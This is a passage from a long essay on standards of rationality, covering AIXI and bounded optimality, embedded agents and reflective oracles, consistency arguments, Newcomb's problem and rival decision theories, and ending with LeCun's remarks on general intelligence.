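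AIXItl therefore beats its rivals by using far more computing time than they do. On a machine that can perform 10^12 operations per step, it could give each program of up to 30 bits only about 1,000 operations. The theorem doesn't cover a rival that runs on the same machine for the same time but uses all 10^12 operations on one good program.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines rationality relative to the machine an agent runs on. It starts from perfect rationality, which means choosing the best possible action at every moment. A chess program could in principle find the best move by searching every line of play to the end, but its clock would run out first. Choosing how long to think doesn't fully solve this, because that choice also takes time.

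They therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine *M* and a set of environments **E** if it is

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} Σ_{E ∈ **E**} p(E) · V(l, M, E)

L_M contains all the programs that machine *M* can run, p(E) is the weight of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of what happens when program *l* runs on *M* in E. If the program takes too long to compute, V includes the consequences. A machine with eight megabytes of program memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the highest expected utility.

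The formula includes all six parts of the context. **E** is the problem class and p gives its weights. The utility function gives the goal, "best" means the highest expected utility, the rivals are the programs in L_M, and *M* fixes the resources.

Russell and Subramanian illustrate the effect of time limits with an automated mail sorter, which has to route each letter before the next one arrives. In a numerical example, they consider three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If having no answer in time is worth nothing, the values are:

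| Program | Deadline at 6 seconds | Random deadline within 10 seconds | Same random deadline, machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| All three in order | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within the ten seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On the faster machine it finishes in time with probability 0.65 and becomes the best of the single procedures. The rational program therefore changes with the machine, even though the letters and the goal stay the same.

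Limits on resources can also change what is rational, and a limited agent's best behaviour needn't be a rough copy of an unlimited agent's. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players are machines with a limited number of internal states.

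We can define the best program without knowing how to find it. Russell and Subramanian can construct one for simple tasks like the mail sorter, but they had not found the best chess program for an eight-megabyte PC. They also define a weaker standard that, roughly speaking, ignores constant factors in machine speed, and they construct programs that meet it under any kind of time pressure. This standard depends less on the deadline, but it still requires a task and a type of machine.

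### Simple rules that fit their surroundings

Advocates of ecological rationality, such as the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, judge a decision rule by how well it fits the environment where people use it. They argue that a simple rule can predict better than a complicated one even with unlimited computation.

Suppose a baker knows that she sells 100 loaves on an average day. She doesn't know that sunny days add 3 loaves and cloudy days subtract 3. Other influences change her sales from day to day with a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the weather adds 9 to the average squared error of her sales forecasts. If she instead estimates its effect from *n* past days by least squares, errors in the estimate add 100/*n* on average. That is 20 with 5 days of records, so ignoring the weather works better, but only 1 with 100 days.

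The estimated rule always fits the past days at least as well as the simple one, because least squares finds the effect that fits them best. A good fit to old data is therefore weak evidence that a rule will predict well. Which rule predicts better depends on the size of the effect, the amount of noise and the number of records.

A Bayesian could object that the baker shouldn't have to choose between ignoring the weather and trusting five noisy days. Suppose the effect varies between bakeries around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 loaves. A Bayesian who knows this will shrink the five-day estimate towards zero, which reduces the average added error to about 6.2, compared with 9 for ignoring the weather and 20 for least squares. This is a fair criticism of any claim that less information is better in itself. But the Bayesian does better only because she knows how large such effects usually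 are, which is also a fact about the environment. Without it, she might shrink the estimate too much or too little.

### A world with another AIXI in it

AIXI chooses its actions as if it stood outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect anything in the game to overwrite his mind. A physical agent is part of the world it acts in, and so are the other agents it meets.

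AIXI's class includes only worlds that a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour this way, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't in the class. The first AIXI therefore gives no weight to the true description of that world, and the theorem that its predictions converge on the truth no longer applies.

Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. If Ann adds Bob's strategy to the possibilities she considers, her best strategy may change. Bob then has to add her new strategy, which may change his, and so on. If neither player randomises, they can't both predict each other correctly and choose the best response, because the loser of any round would have done better to show the other side. Each player needs beliefs that give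 some weight to the other's actual strategy, and game theorists call the difficulty of meeting this requirement the grain of truth problem.

One solution is to give programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the behaviour of programs, including those that use the oracle. A program could ask the oracle whether its own chance of printing 1 is above one half, then print 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints 1, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always prints it. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no with equal probability, which makes the chance exactly one half. Ann and Bob can likewise escape their loop by tossing fair coins.

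A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle belongs to its own class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies, all computable in the limit, that solves the grain of truth problem for every computable game. Even if the players don't know the game at the start, some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. The strategies are easier to compute than AIXI's, but their computing time still has no limit.

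### Agents that predict themselves

The reflective version of AIXI still treats its own policy as separate from the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues instead give weights to whole universes, each of which includes the agent. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about similar agents. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

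Their predictor, the reflective universal inductor, is a weighted mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that an oracle with consistent answers exists and that, with probability 1, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities in every universe in its class. That class includes all computable universes and universes where agents use this same predictor. If such agents plan further ahead and more accurately over time, each agent's behaviour comes close to a best response to its own beliefs.

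The construction limits how many times each program can query the oracle per output, so the agents can't plan over an infinite future. It also requires all agents that use the oracle to share one prior. Reflective oracles avoid both restrictions, but when a program never finishes, they can assign its missing probability to either output arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues also don't know whether a given prior determines a unique inductor. If it doesn't, two agents with the same prior could still start with different predictions.

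Wyeth and Hutter test a more direct approach, called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the combined sequence of actions and observations. They consider an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some incomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never reliably assigns high probability to this pattern. Rescaling its predictions to add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment that continues forever, whatever the actions. The failure may not matter in practice, because nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence.

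An agent inside a world also has less capacity than the world. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model the agent as a finite machine simulated by the environment. It is like a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. An agent scores higher the more complex its future behaviour is, provided that behaviour remains predictable from past experience, and they show that the agent's capacity limits its score. They also use the environment as the reference machine, which makes the choice of machine less arbitrary but means that simplicity depends on the agent's world.

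### Whether an unreachable ideal can guide

AIXI's defenders can reply that an ideal may be useful even if nobody can reach it. In the comments under *Embedded World-Models*, a 2018 post about agents that are part of their environment, one reader gives the example of chess. No computer can search the whole game, but searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning works well. Another points out that engineers often start from an exact but impractical method and add assumptions until it runs. If the result fails, they can look for the cause among those assumptions.

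One critic says that an ideal of this kind is a rule for choosing among practical strategies, and that such a rule, like "search all practical strategies and follow the best", is usually not a practical strategy itself. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every player in the world, without approximating that procedure. The critic adds that many different methods can approach the same ideal, so the ideal can't explain why one of them works well when stopped early.

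The critic illustrates this with two series that converge to π. Ten terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … give about 3.042, while ten terms of 3 + 4/(2×3×4) − 4/(4×5×6) + … give about 3.1418, which is about 400 times closer to π. Similarly, even if AIXItl approaches AIXI as its time and length limits grow, as Hutter expects, it isn't necessarily a good choice for a particular computer.

To rank practical agents by their closeness to AIXI, we also have to define "close". In HeavenHell, the first action decides every later reward. Suppose AIXI chooses that action correctly. One agent copies AIXI at every step except the first, and another copies only the first step. Over 1,000 steps, the first agent agrees with AIXI 999 times and earns nothing, while the second may agree only once and earns every reward. The first agent is therefore closer to AIXI in its actions but further from it in reward.

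A defender would sensibly use reward to measure how close an agent comes to AIXI, taking the gap between their values in the mixture. This ranks all agents, but the order depends only on each agent's own value in the mixture. If AIXI scores 0.9 and two programs score 0.6 and 0.5, the first program is better, as it would be if AIXI scored 0.95. Choosing the program that a given computer can run with the highest value in the mixture is a case of bounded optimality, with AIXI's prior as the weights. Someone still has to choose the reference machine for that prior and specify how long the environment waits for an answer.

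## Consistency and winning as standards of rationality

AIXI's defenders want every rational agent to start from a simplicity prior. A less demanding standard lets agents believe and want anything, as long as their beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. This is perhaps the strongest candidate for a context-free standard, because its rules don't mention an environment and apply equally to a farmer, a firm and a chess program.

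### Avoiding a sure loss

Suppose Mina prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a peach, and a peach to an apple, and will pay 10 cents to exchange any fruit for one she likes better. She starts with an apple. A trader offers her a peach for the apple and 10 cents, then a banana for the peach and 10 cents, then an apple for the banana and 10 cents. She accepts all three offers and ends up with an apple again, 30 cents poorer. After a hundred rounds she has lost $30. Economists call this a money pump. It can't happen to someone who ranks the three fruits from best to worst, because each exchange moves her up the ranking, so she never returns to a fruit she has traded away.

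Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Omar thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of a dry day. He therefore pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so he loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

Other arguments extend these rules to preferences among gambles. If a person's preferences meet a few conditions, such as having no cycles like Mina's, we can assign a number called a utility to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Consistency thus leads to the rule of maximising expected utility, given one's own beliefs and values.

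One could dispute that losing money this way is irrational. If Mina knows that all three offers are coming, she can accept the first, keep the peach and refuse the rest. Clifton and DiGiovanni also mention time-slice rationality, a view on which a person at noon and the same person at one o'clock are different decision-makers. On this view, each Mina may choose sensibly even though the series of Minas loses money. But most people would accept that a sure loss is a bad sign, and the more serious question is how much behaviour a rule against sure losses excludes.

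### A prior for every undominated policy

A Pareto optimal policy is also called "undominated", because no rival does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved that, under certain conditions, every undominated policy has the highest weighted value for some prior. This result is called a complete class theorem.

For the two lever boxes, we can plot each policy as a point, with its value in box A on the horizontal axis and its value in box B on the vertical axis. "Left first" is at (2, 1) and "right first" is at (1, 2). An agent that chooses between them at random can reach any point on the line joining the two points. The first pull wins a coin in only one of the two boxes, so no policy gets beyond this line, and the policies on it are the undominated ones.

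Policies with equal weighted values lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on *w*, the weight of box A. At *w* = 1/2, the line of undominated policies has this slope, so they all tie. At *w* = 0.8 the slope is steeper, and the highest line that any policy reaches contains only "left first". The general proof also uses such lines. When agents can randomise, the set of achievable points is convex, so we can draw a straight line through any undominated point with all the other points on the line or on one side of it. The slope of that line gives the prior.

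The theorem assumes that policies can randomise. Suppose they can't, and both boxes have a third lever that always gives a reward of 0.7. Always pulling the third lever then has a value of 1.4 in each box. No policy dominates it, but it isn't optimal for any prior, because the better of "left first" and "right first" always has a weighted value of at least 1.5. If policies can randomise, tossing a coin to choose the first lever has an expected value of 1.5 in each box, so it dominates always pulling the third lever. The theorem also assumes a finite list of environments. With infinitely many, it needs further assumptions, or limits of priors in place of a single prior.

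The theorem also allows a policy to be optimal under some prior and still be dominated. For someone who is certain of box A, "always left" is optimal, but it ties with "left first", which dominates it. This can't happen if both prior weights are above zero.

Clifton and DiGiovanni stress that such theorems imply little about how people should make decisions. An agent that avoids dominated policies behaves as if it had a prior, but it needn't have written one down or believe it. Someone who cares only about the worst case will toss a fair coin to choose the first lever. An observer can describe this behaviour with *w* = 1/2, even if the person thinks it meaningless to put a probability on box A.

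They also give the example of imprecise probabilities, where a person's belief is a range instead of a number. Suppose someone will say only that *w* is between 0.4 and 0.7. "Left first" is best for part of this range and "right first" for the rest, so both are permissible. "Always left" isn't permissible, because "left first" beats it for every *w* in the range. The person can then use another principle, such as caution or a moral rule, to pick one of the permissible plans without ever choosing a dominated plan or settling on a single prior.

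So consistency rules out Omar's beliefs but few others. Every value of *w* passes the test. So does a prior with equal weights on all functions, which allows no learning from data, and a prior that makes it almost certain that the next emerald will be blue. In AIXI's class of environments, where every policy is Pareto optimal, the rule against dominated policies excludes nothing.

### Making any behaviour consistent

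Consistency leaves values as open as beliefs. If Mina values the entertainment of each exchange at 10 cents, she has lost nothing. Her preferences no longer form a cycle either, because "an apple I kept" and "an apple I got for a banana" are now different outcomes.

The same trick works for any behaviour. If we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the agent is a perfect maximiser. A defender of consistency can reply that this is cheating, because people care about fruit and money, not about performing a particular list of actions. That is true of most people, but it is a claim about what they value, and the rules of consistency don't include it.

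*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn about someone's goals. It assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and stupidity.

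Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Here are four ways to split his behaviour:

| What he wants | How he turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| Money | He overestimates small chances |
| To buy a ticket every Friday | He always takes what he wants most at that moment |
| Nothing | He buys a ticket whatever his goals are |
| To lose money | He overestimates small chances, and picks the option he thinks worst for his goal |

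All four predict the same purchases. Asking him doesn't help, because his answers are also behaviour, and each row can be paired with a planner that produces them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy.

Anyone who wants to help him needs to know which row is right. A helper who believes the first row might teach him about probability, while one who believes the last might burn his savings. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and others, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a helper does, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible case. If the largest possible loss is $1,000, the helper's policy loses at least $500 under some goal he might have. Watching him in more situations would remove the problem if the observer knew that he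 always chose well, but it doesn't without that knowledge.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't favour the first row, even though no-free-lunch results usually don't apply when simple hypotheses count for more. Suppose the shortest description of everything the man would do takes a million bits. Any planner and reward that reproduce his behaviour can't be much shorter than this, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward and print the behaviour. The second and third rows are hardly any longer, since we can build them by adding a short instruction to the description of his behaviour, so they are among the simplest explanations. The first row has to separate his real wishes from his mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue takes more information. The fourth is about as simple as the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

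As with other uses of program length, the choice of language matters. A suitably strange language could encode the correct pair as the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann make their claims only for "reasonable" languages, and acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

In practice, people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that humans share assumptions about what others want and how they fall short of it. They call these assumptions normative because observation cannot establish them. We can therefore test someone's behaviour for consistency only after deciding what kinds of things they might value, and people from similar backgrounds usually decide this without noticing.

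### What the slogan was for

If consistency permits too much, one could judge a way of thinking by its results instead. In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, suggested that "rationality is systematized winning." He had in mind people who lose repeatedly and console themselves that they reasoned correctly and the universe was unfair. He argued that if someone with an "irrational" method predictably does better than you, you should reconsider what you call rational.

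In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that he would have used more technical words if he had foreseen how people would misread him. He restated the idea as a check, which is weaker than a definition, and said that a person's success so far limits how rational they can claim to have been. *rationality and winning* also denies that actual success is a strong measure of rationality, after a reader wrongly took its author to accept "life success" as an important one.

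The usual correction is that rational people maximise their expected winnings, which depend on what they know. Suppose someone rolls two dice out of sight and offers a bet that pays $100 if the total is below 5, costs $10 if it is above 5, and does nothing if it is exactly 5. The bet has an expected value of about $9.44 for someone who has seen neither die, but someone who has glimpsed a six on one of them knows that it will lose $10.

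Someone who may look at one die before deciding whether to accept the bet should do so. She will accept if she sees a one, two or three, and decline otherwise, which raises the expected value to about $14.17. Half the time, looking will lower her hopes to zero, and if all that mattered were having high expectations, it would be better not to look. But she wants the money, and uses her expectations only as a guide to getting it.

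The LessWrong post *Winning is Hard* illustrates how a guide of this sort can be badly wrong. A diner can order oysters or fugu, a fish that is deadly when badly prepared. She knows nothing about fugu, and shellfish has made her ill before, so she orders the fugu and dies, with no chance to learn from the mistake. The post points out that humans avoid many such dangers because evolution and culture have supplied the information, for instance through a dislike of bitter tastes and a fear of snakes.

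One commenter replies that her death isn't a failure of rationality, since people who use the information they have will do well on average across similar choices. The post's defender answers that it is still a failure. Both can be right. By "similar" choices, the commenter assumes a world where restaurants rarely poison people, so trying an unknown dish is usually safe. If most unknown dishes were deadly, most people who reasoned the same way from the same lack of information would die.

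### Virtues and the situations where they lose

The LessWrong comment about no-free-lunch theorems came at the end of a longer argument about the slogan. The original post takes twelve virtues that Yudkowsky had recommended for thinking well and, for each one, looks for situations where practising it loses.

Curiosity can lead someone to taste the wrong berry. Skill in argument is useless to someone alone on a desert island. Empiricism takes time and energy, which a hungry person may not have. Simple tactics are easy for an enemy to predict, and opponents may mistake humility for weakness. Perfection is wasted in a contest that only requires being slightly faster than the next competitor, and scholarship makes little sense for people who can barely afford food.

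But the post says that all these virtues make sense for people working together on something very hard and important, with a fair amount of time and no immediate threat to their lives. It says the site's founders were in this position. The post argues that if rationality has to be a recipe for winning anywhere, hardly any advice will qualify, so discussions are more useful among people who share constraints.

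The main opponent in the thread first objects that the post misreads the virtues, which describe how to think rather than how to behave. Simplicity, for example, means preferring simple explanations, and someone who prefers them can still use a complicated strategy. Humility means being willing to change one's mind, and a shop owner can drop a failed policy without appearing humble.

The post's author replies that thoughts and behaviour are hard to separate. Two equally skilled contractors bid for a job. One accurately estimates 8 to 12 weeks, while the other says 10 weeks at most and wins the contract. The first could hide his doubts and say the same, but then people would respond to his false statements and couldn't correct his real views. The example shows that admitting doubt can lose someone a contract, but not that privately ignoring the doubt would help him finish on time.

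A better reply for the opponent is that people can decide well or badly whether to collect data in a particular case, and a rational person collects it only when that is worthwhile. On this view, the examples show people applying a virtue at the wrong time. Rational people will also adopt any better strategy that someone discovers, so the real skill is choosing which strategy to use when.

Suppose testing a new kind of seed takes 15 sacks of grain this year and should add 5 sacks to every later harvest. A farmer who has 200 sacks and whose family needs 90 recovers the 15 sacks in three years. A farmer who has 100 sacks and whose family also needs 90 is left with 85, and the family starves. Both farmers can follow the rule "compare the losses with the gains" and correctly reach opposite decisions.

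The example supports the opponent's claim that there is a general skill, but it also supports the post. Almost all the useful knowledge is in the numbers, and the second farmer can learn little about seed testing from the first. One reader of the thread compares the slogan to advice that is universally applicable but almost entirely useless. The skill of choosing also takes time to learn. Commenters on *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* say that learning to sort good practices from bad may take years and may never bring enough benefit to justify the time. The post describes rationality as particularly helpful for problems that we don't know how to solve, such as outdoing many competitors as a founder or weighing misleading arguments as a juror.

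Still, some methods remain useful when the situation changes. Another reader mentions simple methods for remembering to carry out a plan, which could help a farmer or a researcher. A method needs the situations to have something in common, and people in very different circumstances still have human memories.

### Counting winners in Newcomb's problem

So far we have assumed that we can recognise winning, but people disagree even about that in Newcomb's problem, the puzzle that Yudkowsky's slogan came from. A being that predicts people's choices correctly 99 times out of 100 sets out two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. It has already made its prediction when you choose.

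Calculating an act's expected utility requires the probability of each state of the world if one performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that "if one performs the act" has more than one reading. *Can you control the past?* distinguishes causal decision theorists, who choose the act with the best effects, from evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news.

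An evidential theorist reasons that taking one box would be strong evidence that the million is there, so one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal theorist says that nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If *q* is the probability that it contains the million, one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

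*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a rule that helps locate the disagreement: the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. A student who reasons "either I'll pass or I'll fail, and in both cases I'd rather not have studied" breaks this rule, because studying affects whether he passes. The contents of the opaque box are independent of your choice in the sense that you can't influence them, but your choice is still evidence about what they are.

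One could try to settle the matter by seeing who ends up rich. Suppose 100 people take one box and 100 take both, and the being is right about 99 in each group:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 99 people get $1,000,000 each | 1 person gets $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 1 person gets $0 | 99 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Evidential theorists point to the bottom row. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, describes this as the main argument for one-boxing and gives the two-boxers' standard response, which is that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but not because they choose better. The first two rows show what two-boxers mean. Whether the box was full or empty, people who took both boxes got $1,000 more than people who took one in the same situation, so everyone who took one box gave up $1,000.

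Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. A lazy heir may be richer than a skilled investor. Wells thinks this distinction gives causal theorists a good defence, and he constructs another problem in which, he argues, evidential theorists end up poorer and can't use the same defence. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, is more willing to judge theories by their success, but denies that Newcomb's problem vindicates evidential theory, because that theory's success there doesn't generalise.

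*Why one-box?* notes that causal theorists, who take both boxes, also think rationality is about winning, which means ending up with the most utility. If a pill turned people into one-boxers, a causal theorist would gladly pay $100,000 to take it before the being made its prediction, because the pill would cause the being to put the million in the box. After the prediction, she wouldn't take it even for free. She can consistently hold that being a one-boxer is profitable and that taking only one box is a mistake.

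Consistency arguments don't settle the dispute to everyone's satisfaction either. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* describes a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. A buyer may take one or neither. The seller has predicted what the buyer will do, with 75% accuracy, and has put $3 in each box she expects him to leave. He can't buy both, so at least one box contains $3, and he must give at least one of them a probability of 1/2 or more of containing the money. A causal decision theorist values that box at $1.50 or more, so he buys it. But the box he buys contains the money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

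Now suppose that on the day before, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The causal theorist knows that he would buy a box tomorrow and expects to lose 25 cents, so he pays. He has lost 20 cents for certain, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. This looks like a strong argument against causal theory. A causal theorist could reply, using time-slice rationality, that the person who pays to cancel is only protecting himself from tomorrow's person, whose choice he can't control. But anyone who uses this reply also gives up the money pump as an argument against Mina.

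### Problems that punish a way of thinking

If winning is the standard, someone can always set up a contest that a given method loses. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagines a being that puts a million dollars in a box only if you are irrational. Another LessWrong reader imagines a being that gives $1,000 to everyone who accepts decision theory A and nothing to anyone else. The followers of theory A then "win", but we learn nothing about theory A from this, since the being could have picked any other theory.

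A natural proposal is to count only fair problems, where payoffs depend on what people do and not on how they decided to do it. The problem with the being that pays followers of theory A is unfair, because two people can behave identically and receive different amounts. Newcomb's problem seems fair by this test, because someone who takes one box gets the same payoff whether they did so because of evidential theory or superstition.

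Causal theorists can dispute this. Of two people who both take both boxes, one may receive $1,001,000 and the other $1,000, depending on a prediction made before either of them chose. One-boxers can answer that "what people do" should include what they are disposed to do, which is what the being predicts. But the two sides disagree about whether to judge people's dispositions or the choices they make, so the definition of a fair problem can't settle their dispute.

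*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory for people who want to judge dispositions. Roughly, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the being's model of the agent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains that the theory's supporters measure the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. They apply this standard even when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Someone who sees the million could take both boxes and gain an extra $1,000, but people who would do so rarely see the million.

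One critic on LessWrong objects that such comparisons assume a view about who the agent is. Suppose two identical twins each decide whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If an agent is a decision procedure, and the twins share one, they decide together and do better by cooperating. The critic then invents a "genetic decision theory", in which everyone with the same genes is one agent. Its followers also expect the twins to cooperate, but it would be absurd to adopt the theory for that reason. A commenter replies that twins often choose differently, so the genetic theory makes a factual mistake. The critic agrees and says this is the point, because we should choose between the theories by asking which describes the situation correctly, not by adding up winnings.

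Excluding unfair problems has another drawback. Thinking uses time and energy, so payoffs often depend on how someone reached a decision. If only fair problems count, we have to ignore the time and energy used for thinking, which bounded optimality treats as part of the problem.

No policy wins every fair problem. The lever boxes are as fair as a problem can be, but no policy gets the full 2 coins in both. One commenter suggests having the decision theories compete in a simulated world full of predictors, as researchers have done with strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. Others point out that the result would depend on how often each problem came up.

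In a problem called counterfactual mugging, for example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on tails. Followers of functional decision theory would pay, so they gain $4,950 on average. In another problem, Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the man follows the theory too, he has children, because he might never have been born if it recommended otherwise. A follower of causal decision theory declines and lives more happily. Functional decision theory would therefore do better than causal decision theory in a world full of muggings, but worse in a world full of Procreation problems.

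The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld argues that there is no neutral measure of performance for such theories. Each theory defines expected value in its own way, and its followers do best by that definition. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers have the higher evidential expected value and two-boxers have the higher causal expected value. Anyone who defines "winning" precisely enough to pick a winner has already favored one theory over the other. In the table of 200 people, for example, both sides can agree on every number and still disagree about who chose well.

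*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further, claiming there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. That doesn't follow from Oesterheld's argument alone. People could still have good reasons to prefer one theory, such as a more accurate account of influence and prediction, but they would have to argue for those reasons directly instead of citing which theory wins more money.

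### Whether any kind of winning is enough

Clifton and DiGiovanni extend this criticism from Newcomb's problem to the whole idea of choosing methods by their performance. They first consider "winning" as avoiding dominated strategies, which they think allows too much. They then consider good long-run performance, a good track record, and agreement with our intuitions about what to do.

Long-run guarantees, such as regret bounds, require feedback and the chance to try again. Clifton and DiGiovanni work on AI safety and want to know whether a given action will help prevent a catastrophe. They can observe only rough proxies for the outcomes they care about, and some mistakes would be permanent.

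A good record helps only if the causes of past success still operate. Human intuition may be a good way to judge people but a bad way to pick shares, because it had a chance to adapt to people but not to stock markets. Even a cautious forecaster who only asks how often similar things have happened must decide what counts as similar. A belief about which causes will continue can't rest entirely on the record of earlier beliefs, because we would then need a reason to expect that record to continue.

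The last meaning is common in arguments about the distant future. Someone may argue that a theory of belief must be wrong if it implies that we have no idea whether our efforts to do good will help. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we judge actions by their consequences, disliking a theory's advice doesn't show that following it would have bad consequences.

This is why Clifton and DiGiovanni turn to principles such as Occam's razor and indifference, which they think we should accept because they seem right on reflection, not because of their results. They don't claim that these principles are true independently of what anyone thinks. They compare them to ethical principles, which people can reflect on and argue about without agreeing on whether there are moral facts. When the principles don't settle a question, Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement, even if this leaves them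 without advice about the long-term future.

Some readers doubted that anyone holds the criticized view, and one said they knew of nobody who thinks that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to tell us what to do. Clifton answered that arguments from sure losses are common in philosophy and on LessWrong, and his co-author added examples of people who reject a theory because its advice seems wrong. Another reader said the criticism was aimed at the claim that one-boxing is objectively better because one-boxers get more money.

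The main objection, from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the supposedly non-pragmatic principles are pragmatic. The commenter argues that we adopted Occam's razor because it has tended to produce correct conclusions, and that we would drop it if it stopped doing so. This may well describe how people came to trust the razor, but it doesn't justify trusting it in the future. Clifton and DiGiovanni cite Yudkowsky's example of the hypothesis that Occam's razor works until October 8, 2007 and then fails. All the evidence before that date fitted this hypothesis as well as it fitted the hypothesis that the razor always works. The obvious reason to reject Yudkowsky's hypothesis is that it is more complicated, but that reason already relies on the razor.

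## How much structure real problems share

People may not need to agree on why simple hypotheses deserve more weight if they all face the same kinds of problem. The LessWrong commenter allowed for this by mentioning "sufficient shared context". Every problem anyone has faced arose in one universe with one set of physical laws, so perhaps everyone already has the same context and one set of methods will work on nearly every problem.

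AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives a plain version of this reply. A learner that beats chance on some sequences must do worse on others, the site says, but those others may be random or designed to trick it. No system can do well in every possible universe, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the whole range of human intellectual abilities, only has to do well in ours.

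The reply makes a mathematical claim and an empirical one. The mathematical claim, which is correct, is that no-free-lunch theorems depend on how we weight the problems, so they don't rule out a method that does well throughout a structured world. The empirical claim is that the problems in our world are similar enough for one method to do well on most of them. A shared physics doesn't guarantee this. All the locks in a city obey the same mechanics, but the key to one front door won't open the next, and a locksmith's picks may open most front doors and still fail on a bank vault. We have to test a method on many different problems to find out how widely it works.

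### LeCun and Hassabis

Two well-known AI researchers argued about this in December 2025. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, who appeared on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025), published on 15 December. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the term for human-level intelligence and humans are specialised. They play chess badly, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search many lines of play.

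Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) quotes his broader argument that we seem general to ourselves because we can apprehend only the problems we can think of, and there are many we can't imagine. At an earlier event in Paris, he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI a misnomer, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

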